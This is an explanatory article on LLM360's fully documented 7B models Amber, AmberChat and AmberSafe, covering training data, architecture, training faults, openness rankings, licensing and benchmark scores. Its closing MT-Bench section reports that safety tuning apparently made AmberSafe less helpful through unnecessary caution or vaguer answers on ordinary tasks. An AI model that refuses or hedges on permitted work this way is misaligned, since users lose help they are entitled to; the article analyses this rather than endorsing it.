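# Amber, AmberChat and AmberSafe: LLM360's fully documented 7B language models

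## Why LLM360 set out to publish a whole training run

Amber is an English-language large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The LLM360 project released it on 11 December 2023, together with 360 copies of the model saved during training, the training text in its original order, the code and the logs. Two tuned versions, AmberChat and AmberSafe, came out with it. Amber was never among the strongest models, even for its size and year. The developers concede this on Amber's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and say their purpose is to make knowledge about training accessible to everyone.

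### How a language model comes about

Training starts from text, which software cuts into tokens, usually words or parts of words. Each token gets a number from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, compared with Amber's 32,000.

The model takes a sequence of tokens and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The adjustable numbers in this calculation are called weights, or parameters, and Amber has 6.7 billion of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

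Pretraining, the first and longest stage, improves the model's predictions. At each position in the text, the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a loss, −log p. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out which direction to change each weight to lower that average, and shifts all the weights slightly. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. In *LLaMA*, the paper on the Meta models whose design Amber would copy, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) used batches of 4 million tokens. They trained their smallest model on a trillion tokens, which took about 250,000 such shifts.

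A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that they do not have to restart training from the beginning after a hardware failure, and the last checkpoint is the finished model. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model Amber's size takes up about 13 gigabytes.

Resuming a run exactly where it stopped takes more than the weights. AdamW, the training algorithm behind both LLaMA and Amber, smooths out the noise between batches by keeping two running averages for each weight. Write g for the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight in the latest batch. With LLaMA's settings, the averages m and v then change at every step like this:

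m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

The weight moves by an amount proportional to m/√v, so it moves steadily when its gradients keep the same sign and hardly moves when they flip back and forth. The two averages, m and v, reach back roughly ten and twenty steps and make up the optimizer state. Anyone who has only the weights must restart with both averages at zero, and the resumed run will diverge from the original.

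Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer them by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as prompts paired with good answers. LLM360 made AmberChat and AmberSafe from Amber this way.

### What "open" meant in 2023

The makers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 do not release the weights. Barolo distinguishes two kinds of release that are both called open. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the finished model and run it. A truly open-source release also includes the data, code, logs and checkpoints, and Barolo still counted few such releases in 2026.

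Most of the well-known open models of 2023 were open-weight, and their makers disclosed less as the year went on. In February, Touvron and colleagues listed the share of LLaMA's training data that came from each source. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplied 67%, and C4, a cleaned version of similar material, supplied 15%. The rest came from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They also gave the learning rates and batch sizes, but did not release the processed text or the training code.

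Meta cut the description of the training data to a paragraph for Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a new mix of publicly available sources totaling 2 trillion tokens, with no data from Meta's own products and with the most factual sources sampled more heavily. It does not name the sources. A checklist in *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an openly published training corpus, shows no information for Llama 2 on quality filtering or the removal of duplicates.

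In the autumn, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark tested. The paper described the model's architecture in detail but gave no data sources, token count or training settings.

*LLM360* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2023), the paper that accompanied Amber, shows this decline in a table of sixteen models, each checked for seven items. The selection below includes BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, and OpenLLaMA, an outside attempt to reproduce LLaMA.

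| Model | Training code | Configuration | Model checkpoints | Optimizer states | Data mix | Data order | Data available | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (Nov 2022) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.34 |
| Pythia (Feb 2023) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.30 |
| LLaMA (Feb 2023) | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | 1.0 |
| OpenLLaMA (May 2023) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 1.0 |
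| Llama 2 (Jul 2023) | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B (Sep 2023) | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | unknown |
| Amber (Dec 2023) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.3 |

One entry, Amber's own, is wrong. It should have six ticks, because Liu and colleagues report later in the same paper that their software never saved the optimizer states. The European Open Source AI Index's *Amber* entry independently confirms the openness of the training data, which it rates as well documented and openly available.

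Liu and colleagues read the table as a trend over time, with newer and more capable models becoming more closed. The last column suggests more specifically that, before Amber, full disclosure was limited to models trained on much less text than the ones people were by then using. Four earlier models had all seven ticks (GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and Pythia), and none of them had trained on more than 0.4 trillion tokens. Every earlier model known to have trained on a trillion or more lacked at least two items.

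The table also leaves out licences, which matter more than checkpoints to many users. Mistral 7B has no ticks, but its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, whereas Meta had released LLaMA to the research community. Mistral 7B was therefore the better choice for a company building a product, though it was of little use to a scientist studying why a model behaved as it did.

### What outsiders could not do

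Liu and colleagues give three reasons for releasing everything, and each corresponds to work that final weights alone do not allow.

The first reason is data provenance. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and if some of them ended up in a model's training text, a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. Anyone can search the training data for the questions if it is public, but otherwise outsiders have to infer what it contains. The team behind Pythia, for example, learned that Jurassic-1, a commercial model, had trained on a public dataset called the Pile by getting the model to reproduce passages from it, and then confirmed the finding in private correspondence. Secrecy also hinders people who want to train a model further, because they cannot tell whether their own documents were already in the pretraining data, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that repeated data does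 disproportionate damage.

LLM360 based its argument for reproducibility on LLaMA, whose recipe looked nearly complete. Outside groups used the published percentages to rebuild its data mix as RedPajama, but the models they trained on it scored lower than LLaMA. Liu and colleagues report averages on four standard benchmarks of 49.7 for LLaMA 7B, 46.1 for the first version of OpenLLaMA and 44.7 for RedPajama's own base model. The cause could be the filtering, the training procedure or something else, and nobody outside Meta could check. Amber later scored lower than LLaMA too, despite nearly identical settings, and LLM360 pointed to the lack of a description of LLaMA's exact dataset.

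The third reason, open collaboration, is mostly about checkpoints. A finished model does not show when an ability appeared during training, whether it came gradually or suddenly, or which text produced it. To study these questions, researchers had to train their own model, and few had the computing power. Touvron and colleagues estimate that pretraining their largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. Published checkpoints allow experiments that need less computation. Liu and colleagues suggest resuming training midway with more Wikipedia in the data, or starting a medical or legal model from a halfway checkpoint instead of tuning a finished model.

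These arguments justify releasing different sets of files. Searching for leaked test questions requires only the data, while rebuilding the model requires the data, code and settings. Checkpoints and optimizer states are useful only for studying a run's intermediate stages or restarting it partway.

### What Pythia had already shown

By the spring of 2023, it was clear that such experiments were worth the trouble. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presented a set of models that the research group EleutherAI made for studying training, not for use. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained two models of each size, one on the Pile and one on a copy with near-duplicates removed, for a total of sixteen. Each model was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, and the eight models in each set received the same text in the same order.

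Every Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints. One holds the untrained weights, ten were saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 were saved every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. The team also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text the models were trained on at each step.

One of their experiments shows how all this is useful. Language models pick up gender stereotypes, for instance about which occupations go with "he". Biderman and colleagues wanted to know how much the pronouns in the training text contributed. For four of the models, they loaded the weights and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then repeated the last 7% of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For one model they also reran the last 21%. Models of every size gave fewer stereotyped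 answers on WinoBias, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The models' general language ability declined very little.

Only the pronouns differed between the original and the rerun, so the comparison isolates their effect. Two models trained on different datasets would have differed in many other ways. This control depends on having the checkpoint, the optimizer state and the data order. Amber cannot support an exact rerun of this kind because its optimizer states do not exist.

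### What LLM360 wanted to add

Liu and colleagues call Pythia a pioneering project and the closest to their own, but consider it dated. By late 2023, developers were training on trillions of tokens, and some were mixing language and code in stages, neither of which Pythia reflects. Amber was trained on about four times as much text as any Pythia model, and with 6.7 billion parameters it outscored the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on public benchmarks.

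Amber does not replace Pythia, though. It comes in only one size, so it cannot show how behaviour changes with scale. Its early checkpoints are also further apart, at about one every 3.5 billion tokens, while Pythia has ten early checkpoints within the first 1.1 billion. Researchers have kept using the older models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), for example, uses ten Pythia sizes at twenty checkpoints each.

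LLM360 also wanted to set a standard for what any model release should contain. The name stands for openness from all angles and for the 360 checkpoints, data chunks and sets of results that the project meant to publish for many of its models. In the launch post, LLM360 (2023) said that people with no graphics processors (GPUs) could study the intermediate results as if the training had just finished on their own machines, while those with at least one could continue from a checkpoint instead of starting from scratch. Sharing the results would also save the computation and energy used to repeat other people's work.

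The project kept to this programme as its models grew, though their size made it harder to publish everything. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, restated the aims as reproducibility, transparency and accessibility when they released a model of 65 billion parameters. They had saved 360 checkpoints but uploaded only 120 by then, because each took up more than 100 gigabytes.

### The partners and the second model

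Three organisations sponsored LLM360: Petuum, a generative AI company; the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi; and Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI computers. Zhengzhong (Hector) Liu, the LLM360 paper's first author, was head of engineering at Petuum and led the language-model team at MBZUAI. Other co-authors came from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Southern California, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of California San Diego.

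LLM360 released Amber alongside CrystalCoder, a model of the same size for English and program code, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and with 143 published checkpoints. Unlike Pythia, CrystalCoder was trained in stages. *CRYSTAL* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first phase used 95% natural language and 5% code, the second raised code to 63%, and a short final phase concentrated on Python and web programming.

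Amber and CrystalCoder were trained on different machines. Amber trained on an in-house cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs. Cerebras (2023) announced that CrystalCoder was trained on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer it had built with the Abu Dhabi company G42, and Tao and colleagues report 37 days of training on 16 of its nodes. Middle East AI News' launch coverage, *New framework for open-source LLMs*, wrongly credited Condor Galaxy 1 with both models.

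## How Amber was trained and what the release contains

### The training text

LLM360 built Amber's training text from three public collections: RefinedWeb, filtered web pages prepared for the Falcon models; the StarCoder data, which is program code; and RedPajama, an independent reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. The table below lists the amounts Liu and colleagues report, with shares calculated from them in the last column.

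| Part | Collection | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | RefinedWeb | 665.01 | 52.8% |
| StarCoder | StarCoder | 291.92 | 23.2% |
| C4 | RedPajama | 197.67 | 15.7% |
| arXiv papers | RedPajama | 30.00 | 2.4% |
| Books | RedPajama | 28.86 | 2.3% |
| Wikipedia | RedPajama | 23.90 | 1.9% |
| Stack Exchange | RedPajama | 21.75 | 1.7% |
| Total | | 1,259.13 | 100% |

Nearly a quarter of the training text is code, although LLM360 describes Amber as an English model. In RedPajama, which imitates the proportions of LLaMA's data, only about 5% of the tokens are code from GitHub (59 billion of 1.2 trillion), according to *RedPajama-Data*. Amber therefore resembles LLaMA much more closely in its settings than in its data.

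The data recipe follows the second version of OpenLLaMA, except that LLM360 added C4. This probably introduced some duplicates, because C4 and RefinedWeb both derive from Common Crawl and LLM360 did no cleaning or filtering of its own. Liu and colleagues say they added C4 because they did not want to introduce duplicates after RefinedWeb's makers had removed them, but that seems more like a reason to leave C4 out.

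LLM360 shuffled the combined text and cut it into 360 equal chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens each. According to Amber's dataset page on Hugging Face, the chunks store the text as token numbers, in sequences of 2,049. Amber processes 2,048 tokens at a time, and the extra token is the prediction target for the last position.

Within a chunk, the files seem to group sequences by source. The opening rows of the preview on the same page all come from arXiv, and the first five gigabytes contain only three source labels, whereas a thorough shuffle would bring up all seven almost at once. The training code may have shuffled the sequences again as it loaded them, so anyone who needs the exact order within a chunk would need to check that code.

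Descriptions of Amber give 1.25, 1.26 or 1.3 trillion training tokens, and all three figures appear in the LLM360 paper. The last two are roundings of the same total, 1,259.13 billion. The 1.25 figure may be that total truncated instead of rounded. It also happens to match the amount of distinct text Amber saw, about 1,245 billion tokens, which is lower than the total because LLM360 had to skip four chunks.

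### The architecture

Liu and colleagues gave Amber the same architecture as LLaMA 7B. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part uses 32 heads in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, expanding its list to 11,008 numbers and shrinking it back to 4,096. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities.

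The parameter count follows from these sizes. In LLaMA's design, each layer has four attention tables of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and three feed-forward tables of 4,096 × 11,008, for a total of 202 million weights. The 32 layers together have 6.48 billion. The tables that convert tokens to lists and lists back to scores add 0.26 billion, bringing the total to 6.74 billion, which developers round up to 7B.

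Amber encodes word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in the attention layers by an angle that depends on the token's position. Liu and colleagues found that full precision was essential for storing the frequencies that determine these angles.

### Settings and computing power

LLM360 also kept LLaMA's training settings as far as it could. The learning rate, which scales the size of each change to the weights, rose over the first 2,000 steps to 3 × 10⁻⁴. It then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. In the usual form of this schedule, the rate η at step t of a run of T steps is:

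η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ + ½ (3 × 10⁻⁴ − 3 × 10⁻⁵)(1 + cos(π (t − 2,000)/(T − 2,000)))

Training also used a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks every weight at each step by a tenth of the learning rate times the weight's value. Gradient clipping at 1.0 scales down the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds 1.

Liu and colleagues report changing only one of LLaMA's settings, the batch size. They trained on 56 machines with four A100 GPUs each and gave each of the 224 GPUs ten sequences at a time, for a batch of 2,240 sequences, compared with LLaMA's 2,048.

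They do not give the number of steps or the length of the run, but both can be estimated from the batch size and the reported speed of about 582,400 tokens per second:

- 2,240 × 2,048 = 4.59 million tokens per step
- 1,259.13 billion tokens ÷ 4.59 million ≈ 274,500 steps
- 1,259.13 billion tokens ÷ 582,400 per second ≈ 2.16 million seconds, or 25 days

Training Amber would have taken 25 days without interruptions, but the actual run took longer. Each chunk of training data took about 760 steps and 100 minutes. The whole run used roughly 134,500 GPU-hours, about an eighth of what Meta used to train its largest LLaMA model.

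A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations per weight. For Amber this gives 6 × 6.7 billion × 1,259 billion, or about 5 × 10²² operations. Each GPU would then have averaged about 105 trillion operations per second, a third of the A100's theoretical maximum.

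### What went wrong

Liu and colleagues report three faults in the training run. They did not repeat the run without these faults, so nobody knows how much each one harmed the model.

The loss became NaN ("not a number") on four of the 360 chunks. A computer returns NaN for an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. A NaN in the gradient spreads to the weights at the next update and ruins the model, so the team skipped these chunks. It planned to retry them later, but they caused NaN losses at every point in the run where it tried them. The team trained on the first four chunks a second time to complete the learning-rate schedule.

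Amber therefore missed about 14 billion tokens, 1.1% of the data, and trained on another 14 billion twice. This probably reduced its ability only slightly. The repetition matters more for studying memorization, because the repeated text came at the end of training. Liu and colleagues do not identify the four skipped chunks in their paper, so it is harder to be certain that Amber trained on a particular document.

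The training software saved the weights after each chunk but not the optimizer states, so every restart from a checkpoint reset AdamW's two averages to zero. Standard versions of AdamW correct for the zero starting values by scaling the averages up, so on the first step after a restart m/√v equals g/|g|, which is either 1 or −1. Every weight then moves by the full learning rate, including weights that would normally barely move because their gradients are mostly noise. The averages recover within a few dozen steps, but the updates before then may already have disrupted training.

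Liu and colleagues suspect that these resets caused the NaN losses. The same four chunks kept failing, which suggests that something in their text also contributed. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because going back to a checkpoint to retry a chunk also reset the optimizer.

**Rounded checkpoints.** The software kept the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format accurate to about seven digits, and did intermediate calculations in BF16, a faster 16-bit format accurate to only two or three. Early in the run, a bug saved the checkpoints in BF16 as well. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so saving a checkpoint could wipe out many small updates.

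This rounding did not harm the run as long as training continued from the weights in memory. But after a restart, the model continued from the rounded weights, and Liu and colleagues think this may have reduced accuracy somewhat. They fixed the bug partway through but do not say at which checkpoint. Researchers who measure tiny changes between early checkpoints could therefore mistake the effects of rounding for changes caused by training.

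These faults may help explain why Amber scored lower than LLaMA, but the larger share of code and the different selection of web pages may also have contributed.

### What can be replicated

The comparison table in the LLM360 paper has a wrong tick for optimizer states, and the paper's conclusion also lists them among the released files. LLM360 wrote in the launch post that it collected them regularly and that they allowed training to resume. The account in the section on faults is more believable because it describes a specific mistake and its consequences, while the other passages cover Amber and CrystalCoder together or LLM360 releases in general.

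Without these states, researchers cannot use Amber for an exact rerun like the Pythia team's pronoun experiment. They can still do a weaker version by starting two runs from the same Amber checkpoint, both with fresh averages, and changing the text in only one. Neither run will match the original, but the reset affects both, so the difference between them still shows the effect of the text. This takes twice as much computation because they must also train the comparison run.

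The data, code and settings are public, so retraining Amber from the beginning is also possible in principle. The resulting model would be similar but not identical, because an exact copy would require knowing where every restart happened and which chunks the team skipped.

The missing states do not affect research that only searches the data or reads the saved weights, for instance to examine the model's internal activations at different stages of training.

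### How outsiders have judged its openness

The European Open Source AI Index, a database run by researchers in the Netherlands, placed Amber seventh in August 2026, one place above Pythia. YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ, OLMo, SmolLM and mT0 stood higher. The index's entry for Amber, last updated in April 2026, covers the base model and its tuned versions together:

| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Base model data | Well documented and openly available |
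| Tuning data | Shared and documented |
| Base model weights | All 360 checkpoints released |
| Tuned model weights | Available to download |
| Training code | Available for both pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Code documentation | Helpful readme files, but only partial comments in the code |
| Hardware architecture | Described, with some details missing |
| Preprint | Covers architecture, design choices, training and tuning |
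| Published paper | Yes, at the Conference on Language Modeling |
| Model card | No intended uses or limitations |
| Datasheet | Better than most, but nothing on funders, purposes, representativeness or legal status |
| Licences | Apache 2.0 for weights, code and data |

The complaints are all about documentation. Optimizer states are not among the twelve items, so their absence did not lower Amber's rating.

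AmberChat also did well in Opening Up ChatGPT, an earlier ranking that the European index replaced. The people who ran that ranking announced in a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, *AmberChat in top 5 most open LLM projects*, that AmberChat had come third. They moved it up to second after LLM360 pointed out that they had wrongly listed Llama as its base model. In the same discussion, LLM360 admitted that it had concentrated on opening up its base models and had not realized how much was missing for the chat models.

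Amber also passed a 2024 review by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The organisation was drafting a similar definition for AI and asked volunteers to check thirteen systems against the drafts. CrystalCoder, Pythia, OLMo and T5 also passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed.

This result is weak evidence of openness. The Open Source Initiative states that LLM360 certified itself. The only reviewer was Victor Miller, an LLM360 employee and a co-author of its paper. Reviewers also assumed that a system could pass without releasing its training data, so the review did not test for the data release that sets Amber apart from most other open models.

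### The books and the data licence

Amber's 28.86 billion tokens of books are the most legally doubtful part of the release. They came from RedPajama's book collection, which combined public-domain works from Project Gutenberg with the Books3 dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* describes Books3 as about 197,000 books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site.

Books3 disappeared from Hugging Face in October 2023, two months before Amber's release, because of reported copyright infringement. RedPajama's copy also became unavailable. In *defunct book subset*, Hugging Face employee polinaeterna deleted the link to the file and added a notice giving the same reason.

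Four authors have since sued Together Computer, the company that published RedPajama. In their *First Amended Complaint* (James, Brown, Lief and Townsend Gides, 2026), filed in a California federal court in April 2026, they allege that Together copied pirated books and encouraged others to do the same. They count more than 190,000 downloads of RedPajama between April and October 2023, and name Databricks and Nvidia among the companies that trained models on it, though Together is the only defendant.

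Amber's dataset page still lists the books at their full 28.86 billion tokens. Since LLM360 reports using its sources without filtering, the chunks almost certainly contain the tokenized text of Books3. RedPajama no longer provides the books, so anyone rebuilding the dataset from the original sources would depend on LLM360's copy. Removing the books from that copy would be awkward because, if the shuffle spread them evenly, each of the 360 chunks contains about 80 million tokens of books and would have to change.

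On the dataset's Hugging Face page, LLM360 gives the licence as Apache 2.0 in one place and as ODC-BY, an attribution licence for databases, in another. It adds that it grants rights over the dataset as a whole but not over the individual contents. This makes ODC-BY the more plausible reading, since LLM360 does not own the web pages and books in the dataset and cannot license them to others. The European index lists only Apache 2.0. The weights and code are consistently licensed under Apache 2.0.

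### Where the files are now

By July 2026 the models' Hugging Face pages were listed under IFM, the Institute of Foundation Models, which MBZUAI launched in May 2025. LLM360 keeps its old organisation page only to keep existing links working, and asks people to use the new name in new code. The sample code on IFM's Amber page still uses the old name.

Each checkpoint has its own branch, a separate version of the files on the same page. A user of the Transformers software library selects one with the "revision" setting:

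```
from transformers import LlamaForCausalLM
model = LlamaForCausalLM.from_pretrained("IFM/Amber", revision="ckpt_100")
```

Without that setting, the library loads the final checkpoint, ckpt_359. One of the developers confirmed in *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a discussion on Amber's Hugging Face page, that the checkpoints are evenly spaced and that each data file corresponds to one of them. Numbering starts at zero, so ckpt_100 should come after 101 chunks, or about 353 billion tokens. The matching data file is train_100.jsonl.

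All 360 checkpoints would take up about 5 terabytes at two bytes per weight and twice that at full precision. The training logs are on Weights & Biases, an experiment-tracking site. LLM360 keeps the code on GitHub, with the data preparation scripts in the amber-data-prep repository and the training code in amber-train.

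## AmberChat, AmberSafe and how the three models score

### AmberChat

LLM360 made AmberChat using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts paired with good answers. SFT usually computes the loss only on the answer tokens.

Accounts of AmberChat's training data differ. The LLM360 paper by Liu and colleagues mentions only the "evolved" instructions used to train WizardLM, an earlier chat model. The Hugging Face model card lists 143,000 rows of that data plus 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The WizardLM dataset has "196k" in its name but only 143,000 rows in its public copy, so LLM360 may have added the conversations to replace missing rows.

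Evolved instructions begin as ordinary prompts, which a language model rewrites over several rounds. Some rewrites make a prompt harder by adding a constraint, requiring more reasoning steps or replacing a general term with a specific one. For example, "Explain how tides work" might become "Explain why some coasts have one high tide a day and others two, without using equations." Other rewrites produce a new prompt on a rarer topic in the same field. Failed rewrites are discarded, and the language model answers the remaining prompts.

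The WizardLM team used ChatGPT to generate tuning examples, so AmberChat learned to answer prompts almost entirely from ChatGPT's output. The examples are public, but people outside OpenAI can't trace what influenced ChatGPT's answers.

LLM360 trained on the data for three epochs, using eight A100 GPUs. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a little below the 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the end of Amber's pretraining. Each GPU processed two examples at a time and added up the gradients from 16 such pairs before each weight update, for a total batch of 256 examples. The 233,000 rows therefore gave about 2,700 updates over three epochs, about 1% of the number in pretraining.

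### AmberSafe

AmberSafe's training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, taken from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built at Peking University. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes 166,800 preference pairs, with prompts covering 19 categories of harm, answers from Llama-family models, and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. LLM360's model card, *AmberSafe*, lists 330,000 rows, presumably from an earlier version of the dataset.

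LLM360 kept only the pairs in which one answer was labelled safe and the other unsafe, and made the safe one the preferred answer. It does not report how many pairs remained. With this filter, the preference depends only on safety, so a more helpful answer is preferred only if it is also the safe one. Every remaining prompt had also received an unsafe answer from some model, so the pairs include few everyday questions from which AmberSafe could learn when caution is unnecessary.

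LLM360 then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method trains directly on the pairs, whereas the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually first trains a separate model to score answers. Write x for the prompt, s for the safe answer and u for the unsafe one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The loss for one pair is:

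M = log [π(s|x) / π₀(s|x)] − log [π(u|x) / π₀(u|x)]

loss = −log σ(βM), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The margin M measures how far training has shifted the model towards the safe answer and away from the unsafe one. At the start the two copies are identical, so M is 0, σ(0) is one half and the loss is 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the safe answer by 4 and lowers that of the unsafe answer by 6, M becomes 10. With LLM360's β of 0.1, βM is 1 and the loss falls to 0.313.

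A margin of 10 can come from small changes to each token, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In 100-token answers, it takes an average rise of 0.04 per token in the safe answer and an average fall of 0.06 per token in the unsafe one. β controls how far the model has to move from its starting point before a pair has little effect on training. At β = 0.1, the loss drops below 0.05 only when M reaches about 30.

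The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the unsafe one drops further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which nobody has labelled. LLM360 limited this shift with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of AmberChat's.

The project seems to have treated AmberSafe as a trial. When a user asked about RLHF in a discussion on Amber's Hugging Face page (sanduntg, in *RLHF*), a developer replied that the team had not used it but had done "one experiment with DPO".

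LLM360 released AmberSafe under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the PKU-SafeRLHF data used to train it is licensed under CC BY-NC 4.0, which doesn't. It is legally unsettled whether a restriction on training data carries over to a model, so a company has reason to check before using AmberSafe in a product.

### Which model AmberSafe started from

LLM360 has given two accounts of how AmberSafe was made. The model card lists AmberChat as the base. In the paper, Liu and colleagues write that they trained AmberSafe on the 90,000 ShareGPT conversations and then on the safety pairs, and add in a footnote that they started from checkpoint 355 instead of the last one.

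The team may have chosen ckpt_355 as AmberSafe's starting point because Amber's new data ran out there. By Amber's numbering, ckpt_355 should come after 356 chunks, the number left once the team had skipped the four that caused NaN losses. The remaining four checkpoints would cover the chunks repeated at the end of the run.

Liu and colleagues mention an early AmberChat trained on ShareGPT alone. If AmberSafe was built on that version, both accounts would be correct, but no source confirms this. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), an outside study of 23 models, also describes AmberSafe as based on AmberChat. It probably relies on LLM360's own descriptions, since it makes the same mistake as the LLM360 paper in expanding DPO as "direct parameter optimization".

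### The scores in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

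| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 41.89 | 74.14 | 30.76 | 34.00 | 45.20 |
| AmberChat | 42.83 | 74.03 | 38.88 | 40.72 | 49.12 |
| AmberSafe | 45.22 | 74.14 | 37.78 | 55.44 | 53.15 |
| OpenLLaMA-v2-7B | 43.69 | 72.20 | 41.29 | 35.54 | 48.18 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.94 | 77.80 | 35.67 | 34.34 | 49.69 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 53.07 | 77.74 | 43.80 | 38.98 | 53.39 |
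| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 52.90 | 78.55 | 48.32 | 45.57 | 56.34 |

AmberSafe's average score beats LLaMA-7B's and nearly matches LLaMA2-7B's, almost entirely because of TruthfulQA. The test accounts for 3.68 of the 4.03 points by which AmberSafe's average exceeds AmberChat's. On the other three tests, AmberSafe averages 52.4 and AmberChat 51.9, both below LLaMA-7B (54.8) and LLaMA2-7B (58.2).

AmberChat's gain over Amber comes mainly from MMLU, where the base model scored not far above guessing. AmberChat probably became better at handling the multiple-choice format, since a few thousand updates on chat data are unlikely to have taught it much about the test's 57 subjects. Tuning did not help every model of the period. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B averaged 46.69, slightly below the base model's 47.01. Liu and colleagues noticed this contrast and left it for later study.

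LLM360 also ran the four tests on all 360 checkpoints. Amber's ARC and HellaSwag scores rose throughout pretraining, while its MMLU score fell at first and then climbed. Its TruthfulQA score tended to fall, which can happen because a model that gets better at imitating web text also gets better at imitating the misconceptions in it.

Amber's TruthfulQA score is in doubt. The paper gives 34.00, but LLM360's model card for Amber gives 43.67. The card's other scores (42.57 on ARC, 73.91 on HellaSwag and 28.53 on MMLU) are much closer to the paper's. The lower figure is more believable, because the other base models in the paper's comparison all score between 33 and 39 on TruthfulQA. If the higher one were right, tuning would have made AmberChat worse than Amber on this test.

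### MT-Bench and the cost of safety tuning

The four leaderboard tests do not show whether a model can hold a useful conversation. MT-Bench tries to measure this with 80 questions, each followed by a second request, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. LLM360 reports these scores on the two tuned models' cards:

| Model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Amber | 2.49 |
| AmberSafe | 4.73 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 5.17 |
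| MPT-7B-Chat | 5.42 |
| AmberChat | 5.43 |
| Nous-Hermes-13B | 5.51 |

AmberChat did as well as a comparable 7B chat model and better than one six times its size. AmberSafe scored 0.70 lower than AmberChat, a drop of about a quarter of AmberChat's gain over the base model.

Safety tuning seems to have made AmberSafe less helpful. MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing, reasoning and coding, so refusing harmful requests should not lower the score. The drop would have to come from unnecessary caution or from shorter, vaguer answers. Either is plausible, because AmberSafe's preferred answers came from Llama-family models and LLM360 had selected them only for safety. A loss of knowledge is a less likely explanation, since AmberSafe's ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU scores stayed close to AmberChat's.

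This reading assumes that AmberSafe started from AmberChat. If the paper's account is right, AmberSafe was never trained on the WizardLM instructions, which may explain some of the gap. LLM360 also gives a single figure per model with no error range. The 0.70-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how much safety training lowers the score.

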